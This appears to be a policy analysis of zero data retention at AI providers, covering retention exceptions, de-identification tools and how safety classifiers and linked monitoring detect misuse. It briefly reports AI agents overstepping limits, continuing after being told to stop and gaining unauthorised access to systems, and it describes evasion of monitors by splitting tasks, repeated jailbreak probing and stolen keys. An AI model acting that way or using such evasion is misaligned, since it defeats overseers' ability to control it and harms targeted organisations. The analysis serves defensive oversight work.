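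Microsoft handles its real-time filters separately. Every customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act, but turning them partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. The eligibility conditions are the same as for modified abuse monitoring, and a customer can apply for both. A customer with both approvals could have no ordinary filtering and no human review. Only the automated review would remain, and Microsoft says only that it "may" take place. Combining the two changes removes far more protection than either alone, and a hospital that only wants to keep its notes private has little reason to request both.

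OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that automated checks still run under ZDR, but only on one request at a time. It also describes a planned system that would produce a limited alert giving the type of activity involved, and compares this alert with what OpenAI's current safety systems produce. The comparison suggests that OpenAI's staff already learn that a ZDR customer has triggered a check, though they can't read the text that triggered it.

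Anthropic says it uses the classifier results it keeps under zero data retention (ZDR) to enforce its usage policy. If one customer's scores showed fifty probable malware requests in a day, Anthropic could see that something was wrong with the account. Its staff could not tell from the scores alone whether the customer was an attacker or a law firm reviewing evidence in a hacking case.

### Why "zero" is inexact

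All of these arrangements have exceptions, and the most common is for suspected images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and keeps any image that its classifier flags for manual review, even under ZDR. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. AWS may also block, store and review a flagged image on Bedrock and report it to the authorities. If a classifier wrongly flags a clinical photograph sent by a children's hospital, a reviewer could see the patient's picture even if the hospital's contract provides for zero retention.

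Anthropic's exception is much broader. Its automated systems can flag a conversation for any suspected breach of its usage policy, and it can keep flagged content for up to two years, with or without ZDR. The material most likely to be flagged, such as a hospital's poisoning cases or a defence lawyer's fraud files, can therefore be kept just as long under ZDR.

The exception also applies to long programming sessions. When Anthropic flags a Claude Code session for a policy violation, it may keep the associated inputs and outputs. A session can run for hours and take in many files, so a customer should ask whether "associated" means one exchange or the whole session.

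Anthropic's exception preserves more safety evidence than OpenAI's version of ZDR. Anthropic's staff may still have the flagged text when they need to decide whether a customer is dangerous or merely works with dangerous subjects, whereas OpenAI's staff would normally have only the alert. A hospital could reasonably prefer OpenAI's terms for that reason, while someone worried about misuse would prefer Anthropic's.

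OpenAI can withdraw ZDR or modified abuse monitoring from an individual customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing. It may then store requests that its classifiers flag on those models, and its staff may read them. This arrangement, called Safety Retention, gives investigators new evidence from the customer they suspect without exposing the rest of that customer's traffic. But it can't recover the requests that first aroused suspicion, and an attacker who receives the notice can stop sending harmful requests.

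On Bedrock, the exception depends on the model. In April 2026 AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no storage of prompts or answers and no human access to them. By November AWS was keeping flagged requests to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for full zero data retention (ZDR) on these models. AWS and the model's maker decide together for each account and model. Data handling for older Claude models did not change. A hospital that approved Bedrock in April based on the earlier description would need to check the retention terms for each OpenAI model it uses.

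Google Cloud uses the term "zero data retention" (ZDR) most loosely. It describes the 30-day logs for its Google Frontier Models category as meeting ZDR standards for customers with master agreements, because the logs stay inside the customer's environment and Google has no right to human review. A law firm that had promised a client "zero data retention" would find it hard to justify storing prompts for a month by saying that no human at Google could read them. As of November, the category contained only one model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work.

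Providers also keep a short-lived cache of the numbers the model computes from a long document, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work if the customer sends the document again. OpenAI may hold this cache, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, and ZDR permits this. On supported Gemini models, Google Cloud may write its cache to durable storage for up to 24 hours. This is the default, so a customer who wants nothing stored has to turn it off. Anthropic keeps its cache in memory only. A one-day cache poses much less risk than a two-year copy of the text, but a hospital whose policy forbids any storage at rest would still need to know about Google's.

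### Features that fall outside

ZDR fits the hospital's discharge summary well, because the task needs one prompt and one answer, and the provider doesn't need to keep either. The law firm's assistant is harder to cover. It might process thousands of contracts overnight as a batch, store the documents for later questions, run code to build a timeline and query an outside case-law database. The provider has to hold data for the first three tasks, and the fourth sends data outside the provider's systems. The table shows how long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep this data even when the customer has ZDR.

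| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs | Until someone deletes them | 29 days |
| Stored files | Until deletion or a chosen expiry date | Until deletion or a chosen expiry date |
| Code execution | While the temporary container exists | Up to 30 days |
| Outside tools through MCP | Depends on the tool's operator | Anthropic's standard policy, plus the operator's own |

Stored files can easily outlast the monitoring logs that the firm was worried about. If nobody deletes the documents after a case ends, they could remain on the provider's servers for years, whereas the default monitoring log, had the firm left it on, would normally have expired after 30 days.

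When a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google Cloud keeps the search queries for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. When a model uses Google Maps, Google Cloud keeps prompts, context and answers for 30 days. Customers can't turn off this storage while using these features, though Google offers a different web search service for those who need zero data retention. Google's Deep Research agent, which does long web investigations, stores sessions for seven days unless the customer deletes them sooner. On Azure, Microsoft stores files, batch jobs and conversation histories in the customer's own part of the cloud, where the customer can delete them. This storage continues even if Microsoft approves the customer for modified abuse monitoring.

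Whether a developer notices the gap depends on the product. For Claude Code on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic automatically disables certain features that need storage. On its API, Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on the system to block such features. A developer at the law firm could add file storage, see it work and never learn that the firm's arrangement didn't cover the stored documents. Anthropic's separate HIPAA setting is stricter, because the API rejects most requests that use an uncovered feature and returns an error naming it.

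Upgrading a tool can take a customer outside ZDR. Older versions of Anthropic's web search tool qualify, but versions from February 2026 onwards filter the results using code execution, which doesn't. Developers who know this can keep the newer tool within ZDR by turning the filtering off.

ZDR for Anthropic's API also does not cover some whole products, such as the chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans, its Excel add-in and the test area of its developer console. A firm could therefore have ZDR for its software but not for its lawyers' chats in the Claude app on an Enterprise plan. The firm can set how long the app keeps those chats, but they are still stored for that period.

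### Consumer accounts and temporary chats

Personal subscribers have fewer options. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic likewise excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans.

Instead of zero data retention (ZDR), many consumer apps offer "temporary" or "incognito" chats, which mainly keep a conversation out of the user's visible history. The provider usually still stores the conversation for a while. When OpenAI introduced temporary chats in ChatGPT in 2024, it said it might keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When Google launched temporary chats in its Gemini app in 2025, it kept them for up to 72 hours.

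A stored temporary chat is more useful for abuse monitoring than a request under ZDR, because the provider may still have the text when a pattern emerges. But it is a poor substitute for the hospital's own arrangement when a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a personal account. The provider would store the notes without a BAA, and the hospital would have no log showing that they had left.

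## Switching monitoring off by subject matter

The settings described so far apply to a customer or one of its projects, whatever the requests are about. A hospital with zero data retention (ZDR) has it for job adverts as well as patient notes, while a patient who types the same symptoms into a personal account does not have it. Exempting only medical or legal content would leave more requests open to abuse monitoring, but someone would have to decide which requests qualify. The customer could send them through a separate workspace or product, its software could label each one, or the provider could run a classifier that recognises the topic.

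### Workspaces and labels

OpenAI already ties an account setting to subject matter in the case of US patient data. The *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which is part of OpenAI's business associate agreement, lets a customer use zero data retention (ZDR) or modified abuse monitoring only for patient data unless the customer and OpenAI have signed separate terms. The customer must describe any other use in writing and wait for approval. It must also make sure that its software sends patient data only through projects where the setting is active.

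OpenAI may indefinitely keep the type, date, count and confidence score of each safety classifier's results, but not the text or a summary of it. If the results point to persistent or serious violations, OpenAI can withdraw the setting and end the BAA. But these results concern safety, and the guide mentions no check on whether a request was medical. If the hospital's marketing team used the exempt project, that would break the terms, but OpenAI's monitoring log would contain no text to reveal the misuse.

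Labelling each request could be more precise. The hospital's software can detect whether a doctor pressed "summarise notes" or "draft a letter to suppliers", and could add a field to the request to record which. None of the settings described so far uses such labels, but software can get much the same result by using an exempt project's key for the first button and an ordinary project's key for the second.

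A label lets the provider decide whether to log a request without examining the text, but the provider has to trust the customer to apply it correctly. A cautious developer might label everything medical, and someone who stole the hospital's key could do the same. Labels suit software in which each button does one job better than they suit the law firm's assistant, where a lawyer might ask about a client's contract and then about train times in the same conversation.

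### ChatGPT Health

In January, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a separate space for consumers' health conversations, to a small group of early users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), health chats, files and connected medical records were stored apart from a user's other conversations, with extra encryption. ChatGPT could use context from ordinary chats in Health but could not carry health information back out. OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on Health conversations.

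The launch post announced no change to safety review. OpenAI currently lets authorised staff and contractors read consumer content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. The promise about training affects only the last of these purposes. ChatGPT Health separated a user's health chats from their other chats, but OpenAI never said that its safety staff couldn't read them.

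Health privacy law did not fill the gap either, because HIPAA does not apply to consumer health products, as OpenAI acknowledged in *What is ChatGPT Health?* Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026).

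OpenAI gave up the separate space for health conversations in July. Among people who had access to it, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone planning meals, for example, would mention an allergy without thinking of it as a health question. A member of the product team told reporters that people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). An exemption from monitoring that applied only in the separate space would have missed most of the conversations it was meant for.

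Users can now let ChatGPT draw on their connected records in any chat. In July OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used those records, whatever the user's settings. By November 19, OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) excluded only the synced records from training, so OpenAI could train on conversations that referred to them if the user's settings allowed it. Geoghegan had warned of this kind of change. The notice also allows OpenAI to use health information to prevent misuse, and to share it with outside companies that help with safety monitoring.

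Some of the old separation survives, because early users' chats remain in a "Health Project" whose memories stay inside it, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. OpenAI offers no BAA for the consumer feature and directs hospitals and insurers to ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians instead. A doctor who wants the legal protection of a BAA therefore has to choose the right product before typing anything.

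### Letting a classifier decide

With a topic classifier, users and developers would not have to do this sorting themselves. OpenAI probably has one already, since it suggested that users move to Health when they raised a health question in an ordinary chat, and it could count the health conversations that took place outside Health. Neither announcement gives the accuracy of any such classifier.

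A topic classifier has to read a request to decide whether to switch monitoring off for it. This may matter little to a hospital that objects only to storage and human readers, since a topic classifier, like a safety classifier, need not keep a copy. But its results can also be sensitive. A record that one person's account sent forty requests marked "oncology" would reveal a good deal, even without the text of the requests.

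The classifier will also make mistakes. Suppose 5% of a provider's 1,000,000 requests are medical. Its classifier correctly labels 97% of the medical requests and wrongly labels 2% of the others as medical. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a real classifier.

| Requests | Exempt from logging | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 medical | 48,500 | 1,500 |
| 950,000 other | 19,000 | 931,000 |

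The provider would still log 1,500 medical requests and would not log 19,000 non-medical ones, which would make up about 28% of the exempt traffic. The proportion is so high because non-medical requests outnumber medical ones by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If only 1% of requests were medical, about two-thirds of the exempt traffic would be non-medical. In a hospital's own account, where perhaps half the requests are medical, the proportion would fall to 2%, but the hospital can already get a setting that covers the whole account.

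The provider could raise the confidence score required to exempt a request. If that cut the share of non-medical requests wrongly exempted to 0.2%, only about 1,900 of them would go unmonitored. But the classifier would probably also fail to exempt more of the medical requests, so the provider would have to trade its customers' privacy against its own ability to find misuse.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as medical. OpenAI's examples include choosing a restaurant that suits a diet and planning a weekend around a recent injury. Legal material is even harder to classify, because its confidentiality depends on who sent it and why. The same lease could come from a client's file or a law student's homework, and a classifier that reads only the lease can't distinguish the two.

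### Requests that are both medical and dangerous

Even a perfect topic classifier would exempt some of the requests that safety staff most need to see. A question about how a pathogen resists antibiotics is medical whether it comes from a hospital microbiologist or from someone who wants to cause an outbreak. A nurse, a poisoner and a suicidal teenager could all ask for the maximum dose of the same painkiller. The person's other requests may be the best clue to which of them is asking, but an exemption from logging would keep those out of the logs too.

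Providers could let a safety flag override the medical exemption. OpenAI already runs extra checks on biological requests in ChatGPT and its API, according to OpenAI's *Privacy and policies*. If a check flagged a medical request, the provider could store the text, as Anthropic can with flagged content under ZDR. Poison units and infectious-disease laboratories would then lose the exemption most often. Keeping only the check's score, as OpenAI does for patient data under its BAA, would protect those customers, but the provider would not have the text as evidence.

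The case for an override seems stronger for pathogens than for drug doses. Few clinicians need a model's help to make a microbe spread more easily, and one successful attacker could harm a great many people. Clinicians routinely ask about doses, so a provider that stored every flagged question would collect a large amount of patient data for a smaller gain in safety.

An exemption also gives people a reason to disguise other requests as medical. With a topic classifier, this might take only a sentence claiming to be a doctor, or an invented patient history. Suppose that 100 of the 950,000 non-medical requests in the example are malicious. If the classifier mistook these for medical requests at the same 2% rate as the rest, about two would escape logging. If the attackers learned to disguise their requests well enough to succeed nine times out of ten, 90 would escape. The classifier's overall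 rate of false marks would still be close to 2%, so the provider could test it on ordinary traffic and miss the problem.

A separate workspace is harder to exploit in this way because an outsider would need an approved account or a stolen key. Approved customers might still be tempted to misuse the exemption, though in less serious ways. For example, a software company that sells to both hospitals and advertisers might run all its traffic through the exempt workspace because its advertising clients also like privacy.

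### Removing identifiers before logging

The main alternative is to keep a record of every request but remove identifying details. Software finds names, dates, addresses and record numbers, and replaces each with a placeholder such as "[PATIENT]". A safety reviewer could then read a question about a lethal dose without learning whose notes it came from. The provider could treat all requests alike, so nobody could avoid monitoring by pretending a request was medical.

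The customer can remove personal data before sending a request, or the provider can remove it before writing to its log. If the customer removes it, more copies are protected, since prompts also end up in application logs and debugging traces, as *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out. If the provider removes it, the model can work with the full notes, so the summary can still name the right patient, but the hospital has to trust the provider to remove the data properly.

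This approach has a basis in law for hospitals. HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method lists the identifiers to remove. Text that meets the standard is no longer protected patient data, but it is difficult to find every identifier.

Researchers measure these tools by recall, the share of real identifiers a tool finds, and precision, the share of its removals that were real identifiers. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, dates and passwords. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) reported very high recall on general text written for testing but much lower on invented medical and legal questions.

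Others have tested Privacy Filter on more realistic records. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, used hospital notes in which realistic fakes replaced the real identifiers. He compared Privacy Filter with his own toolkit, which combines fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a larger language model running on a single graphics card. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, used 1,067 American police reports, which criminal defence firms handle daily. They built their tool, bc2, for California prosecutors, who must by law make a first charging decision without seeing names or race.

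| Text | Privacy Filter as released | Tool built or tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|
| General test text (OpenAI) | Found 98% | Not tested |
| Invented medical and legal questions (OpenAI) | Found 80% | Found 96% |
| Nursing notes (Burkin) | Found 33% | Found 99% |
| Discharge summaries (Burkin) | Found 29% | Found 95% |
| Police reports (Walia and colleagues) | Left a name in 67% of reports | Left a name in 2% of reports |

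Burkin and Walia's team each compared their own tool with one that nobody had adapted to the material, and Walia's team had used the same police reports to improve bc2, so the real gap may be smaller. But OpenAI's own tests also suggest a gap, and Privacy Filter reached its 96% after further training on a tenth of the available examples. OpenAI also urges extra caution in medical and legal work and says the tool does not guarantee anonymity.

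*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector, Privacy Filter, found 97% of patients' names in Dutch hospital notes but only 13% of healthcare organisations. Part of the reason is that it has no category for organisations. It also relies on explanatory phrases, which nurses writing in a hurry seldom add. In OpenAI's tests, it found 86% of details that followed a phrase such as "this is my home landline number", but 58% of those without such a clue.

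Other tools do better, though a tool that finds most identifiers can still leave many notes exposed. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that found 88% of identifiers in 1,381 Stanford notes that averaged 7.4 identifiers each. If its misses were spread at random, about six notes in ten would still contain at least one missed identifier. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that some large general models found 97% or 98% of identifiers in notes about children with cancer, while older tools found between 57% and 80%.

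Burkin's results allow a rough comparison with the topic classifier in the earlier example. His discharge summaries contained about 59 identifiers each. If all 50,000 medical requests were like them, the topic classifier would leave 1,500 complete summaries in the log, with about 88,000 identifiers. Burkin's most thorough combination of detectors missed nearly three identifiers per summary, so it would leave about 139,000. Privacy Filter as released would leave about two million. If the requests were like the short nursing notes instead, the topic classifier would leave about 1,000 identifiers and Burkin's combination about 400.

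Counting identifiers therefore doesn't settle which approach protects patients better. But a stray date in a cleaned summary usually reveals less than a full summary with the patient's name, and removing identifiers keeps all 1,000,000 requests available for monitoring. A provider with a well-tested tool would do better to remove identifiers than to exempt a topic. Removal would need more computing power, since Burkin's language model took 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, or over four days for 50,000 on one graphics card. A large provider could supply that, but it would have to hold the original text until the software had cleaned it.

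Removing too much can hide information that a reviewer needs. The general-purpose software tested on the cancer notes mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for identifiers. A reviewer who can't see the name of a drug can't judge whether a question about its dose was dangerous. People's names can also be evidence, for example when someone sends fifty requests about the same former partner. Giving each person a consistent placeholder would preserve the pattern, and bc2 does this across the documents in a case. To do it across months of requests, a provider would have to store a link between each placeholder and a real person, which is the kind of record the hospital wanted to avoid.

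Text can also identify people after their names are removed. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a model could pick out reports in which the arrested person was not white, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.82 with all the information, 0.70 after removing names, skin colour and mentions of race, and 0.63 after also removing locations and further physical details. Similarly, a rare diagnosis and the name of a small town might together identify a patient.

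Removing names helps law firms less because their duty of confidentiality covers the facts of a case as well as the people in it. A memo about a planned takeover could reveal the deal to anyone who follows the industry, even with both companies' names removed.

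## What checks on single requests catch and miss

When a provider stops storing requests, its real-time classifiers usually keep running. Providers have made these classifiers accurate, and they need little compute, at least for the most dangerous subjects. But a classifier that examines one request at a time can miss misuse spread across several requests that look ordinary on their own, including some of the misuse that worries providers most.

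### How a classifier works when nothing is stored

A classifier needs the prompt and the answer so far, and it can score both while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail such a system, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a large set of internal numbers for each one. Anthropic's system first applies a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses numbers the model has already produced. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000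 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The system tracks a running average of the probe's scores so that a single alarming word does not stop an answer. It has to carry only one number from each token to the next. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight, and stops the answer if the result is too high. None of these steps requires the provider to keep the text afterwards.

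A single request can include the earlier turns of a conversation. A provider that stores nothing has no copy of those turns, so the customer's software normally sends them again with each new message. If a doctor has been talking to the model for an hour, the classifier may be able to check the whole hour's conversation, but not the doctor's conversation from yesterday or one that a colleague is having at the same time.

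### Accuracy and cost

Anthropic's first system of this type was expensive and refused too many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs. In the table, a serious jailbreak is a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

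| Design | Running cost, oldest design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the oldest design in the table still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1%. At that level, a provider has little financial reason to leave any customer's traffic unchecked.

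The evidence on detection is good but more limited than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the newest design, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one serious jailbreak. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found three or four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attacks, the probe alone let a harmful answer through in about 1.4% of cases.

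Anthropic also ran the newest design alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. Out of every million requests, it would have sent about 55,000 to the second classifier and refused about 500. A hospital laboratory would probably see a higher rate, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

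All these figures concern weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from the text. Fraud and hacking are harder to recognise this way, because an honest person and a criminal may want the same answer. A classifier that is accurate on weapons may therefore be less accurate on other things a provider's usage policy forbids.

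### Why a flag needs a reader

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag nine or ten harmful requests and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

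Making the classifier stricter would help only if it became far more accurate. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, without any loss of detection. Anthropic's measured refusal rate of 0.05% is impressive but still about fifty times too high.

How the provider should handle 1,000 false alarms depends on what a flag leads to. If the system only withholds an answer, it wrongly refuses 1,000 requests in a million, which most people would accept to stop someone making a weapon. A toxicologist who is refused can rephrase the question or look up the answer elsewhere. But if each flag led to a suspended account, the provider would cut off about a hundred innocent customers, including some hospitals, for every guilty one.

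A reviewer who can read the flagged text can clear most of these false alarms. At five minutes per flag, one person could review all 1,010 in about 84 hours, or two weeks of work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that human reviewers still add value in this way, even as automated review improves.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's staff may have only the alert. At Anthropic, they may have the flagged message but not the unflagged ones that would explain it. They then have to ask the customer or decide from the scores.

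### What linking requests adds

Stored requests also help before anyone reads them, because software can combine weak evidence from many requests.

Suppose the scores of normal requests follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve with an average 0.5 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) To flag only 0.1% of normal requests, the provider must set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the normal average. It then detects only about 0.5% of harmful requests.

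If the provider can link 64 requests from the same source and add up their scores, the gap between a harmful total and a normal one is 64 times as large as for a single request. If the scores vary independently, the random spread grows only eightfold, because chance variations partly cancel out and the spread increases with the square root of the number of requests. The two kinds of source are therefore 4 standard deviations apart instead of 0.5. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the provider detects about 82% of the harmful sources.

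The provider would also have far fewer false alarms to review. The 0.1% false alarm rate now applies to sets of 64 requests, and a million requests make only 15,625 sets, so the provider would wrongly flag about 16 of them.

The gain is smaller in practice, however, because real requests are not independent. A toxicologist's questions all score slightly high for the same reason, so the provider learns little from the sixty-fourth that it couldn't have learned from the first few. If every pair of scores from one source has correlation r, the separation becomes 0.5 × √(64 / (1 + 63r)), which falls quickly as r rises.

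| Correlation between one source's requests | Separation in standard deviations | Harmful sources detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.1 removes most of the benefit, though 5% is still about ten times better than the figure for a single request. Adding up scores works badly when innocent specialists also build up high totals.

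The calculation needs only the scores and a way to tell which ones belong together. A provider that kept every score under ZDR, including those too low to trigger a flag, could therefore get some of the gain without storing any text. Anthropic keeps classifier results for ZDR customers. But a total can't show that five ordinary questions are steps in one plan, or that two accounts are being used for the same plan. Software or a person has to compare what the requests were about to find that out.

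### Misuse that spans several requests

The pattern providers mention most is a task split across separate requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for an attack. They might also come from a hospital's security team checking its own defences, so linking the requests helps the provider decide what to investigate but doesn't establish whether the user is planning an attack.

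Non-technical tasks can also be divided across requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses the example of people who try to get remote jobs under false identities. They ask for a cover letter and then for help with interview questions, as any honest applicant might. According to the paper, a provider can't detect this kind of misuse from individual prompts and has to consider many sequences of requests from different users.

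Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers gave Claude small tasks that seemed innocent, without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the operation had thirty targets and that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

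Anthropic's threat report of September 10, 2026 describes a larger operation, against roughly fifty organisations in education, healthcare, finance, government and other fields. Anthropic calls it GTG-10007 and attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates studying computing. A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel. The operators stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Their software kept lists of targets and stolen passwords between sessions, so each session could continue where the last had stopped. A check that discards every request would have had much less information about the operation's progress than the attackers' software had.

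*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites this operation to explain why screening individual requests is not enough. The example is fair, but Anthropic did find the operation and ban the accounts, and a check on single requests might well have flagged some steps, such as writing code to break into a security product. The case is stronger evidence that attackers now divide their work on a large scale than that ZDR would have hidden the whole operation.

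Repeated probing is a simpler pattern. If a check stops 99.9% of independent attempts, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic's report describes an unnamed AI developer that sent over twelve thousand requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a much larger operation. A provider that linked the requests would have had thousands of failed attempts as a warning before the larger operation began.

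Attackers may also coordinate many accounts. According to the same report, Chinese AI companies used networks of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which worked partly through a pool of nearly 5,000 such accounts. ZDR would have mattered less here, because Anthropic finds these networks partly from metadata, which is information about an account and its activity other than the text. A provider can often spot thousands of accounts behaving alike without reading their requests.

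Metadata is less useful when an attacker uses a genuine customer's credentials, because the requests appear to come from a known customer with a payment history and a signed contract. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an organisation's API key, the secret code that identifies its software to the provider, and used it to run attacks for about three weeks. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In its post on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

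Hospitals and law firms have a direct interest in monitoring that compares requests over time, because it can reveal a stolen API key. If a hospital's account normally handles discharge summaries and suddenly sends questions about another company's servers, software that stores past requests should detect the change. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has only the volume and timing of requests and any classifier scores. The hospital can compare requests itself if it keeps its own log, but a thief's requests may bypass the hospital's software and never appear in that log.

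Sometimes an AI agent exceeds its instructions without anyone intending misuse. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Pogorelec's examples include an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

A single-request check can catch an agent that disobeys an instruction if the instruction is still in the text being checked. But on a long task, the software running the agent may shorten the history to save space, or hand part of the work to another agent that never received the instruction. If the law firm's assistant was told not to contact the other side, and a second agent without that instruction drafts and sends them an email, the request to send it looks normal.

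### How well linked monitoring works in tests

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. A monitor that read only the current message detected 78% of these conversations, while one that read the whole conversation detected 96%.

This comparison concerns a single conversation, which a provider with ZDR can often still read because the customer's software sends it again. It suggests that the provider's classifiers should use all the text they receive. It provides little evidence about what happens when the pieces arrive in separate sessions. Both monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of innocent conversations, a hundred times the false-alarm rate in the examples above.

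More history did not help with every problem. Pramod and colleagues also tested agents that obeyed malicious instructions hidden in an email or another outside source, an attack to which the law firm's assistant is exposed. When monitors read the whole conversation, one that judged whether the tasks together were harmful did about as well as chance, while one that judged the agent's latest action separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly. A provider that stored a month of requests could still miss this kind of attack if its monitor judged only whether the tasks together were harmful.

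The monitor that judged the whole conversation also had poor timing. In the divided tasks, it usually raised its first alarm before the agent had done anything harmful, and only 17% of its first alarms fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Such early alarms can interrupt people who would never have gone further. With most of the models tested, even monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step.

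Brown and colleagues tested monitoring across accounts, which is closer to what providers lose under ZDR. Their system gives each request a suspicion score and converts its text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups the request with earlier ones that have similar numbers, regardless of who sent them. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model processes the most suspicious examples together to check whether they belong to one operation. About 99% of requests skip this last step, so most users would notice no delay.

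The researchers hid simulated attacks among a hundred times as many innocent conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, the linked monitor caught 66% of the attacks, and a monitor that read one session at a time caught 55%. To catch 85%, the linked monitor had to refuse 4.3% of innocent conversations and the single-session monitor 9%. When there were only ten times as many innocent conversations as harmful ones, the linked monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks.

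These gains are worthwhile but much smaller than the jump from 0.5% to 82% in the calculation. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrowed as innocent traffic grew, and a large provider would have far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one. A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would also mean 14,700 mistakes in every million conversations, too many for a team of reviewers to read. However, the researchers used a small, older model as the monitor, and a provider could use a stronger one.

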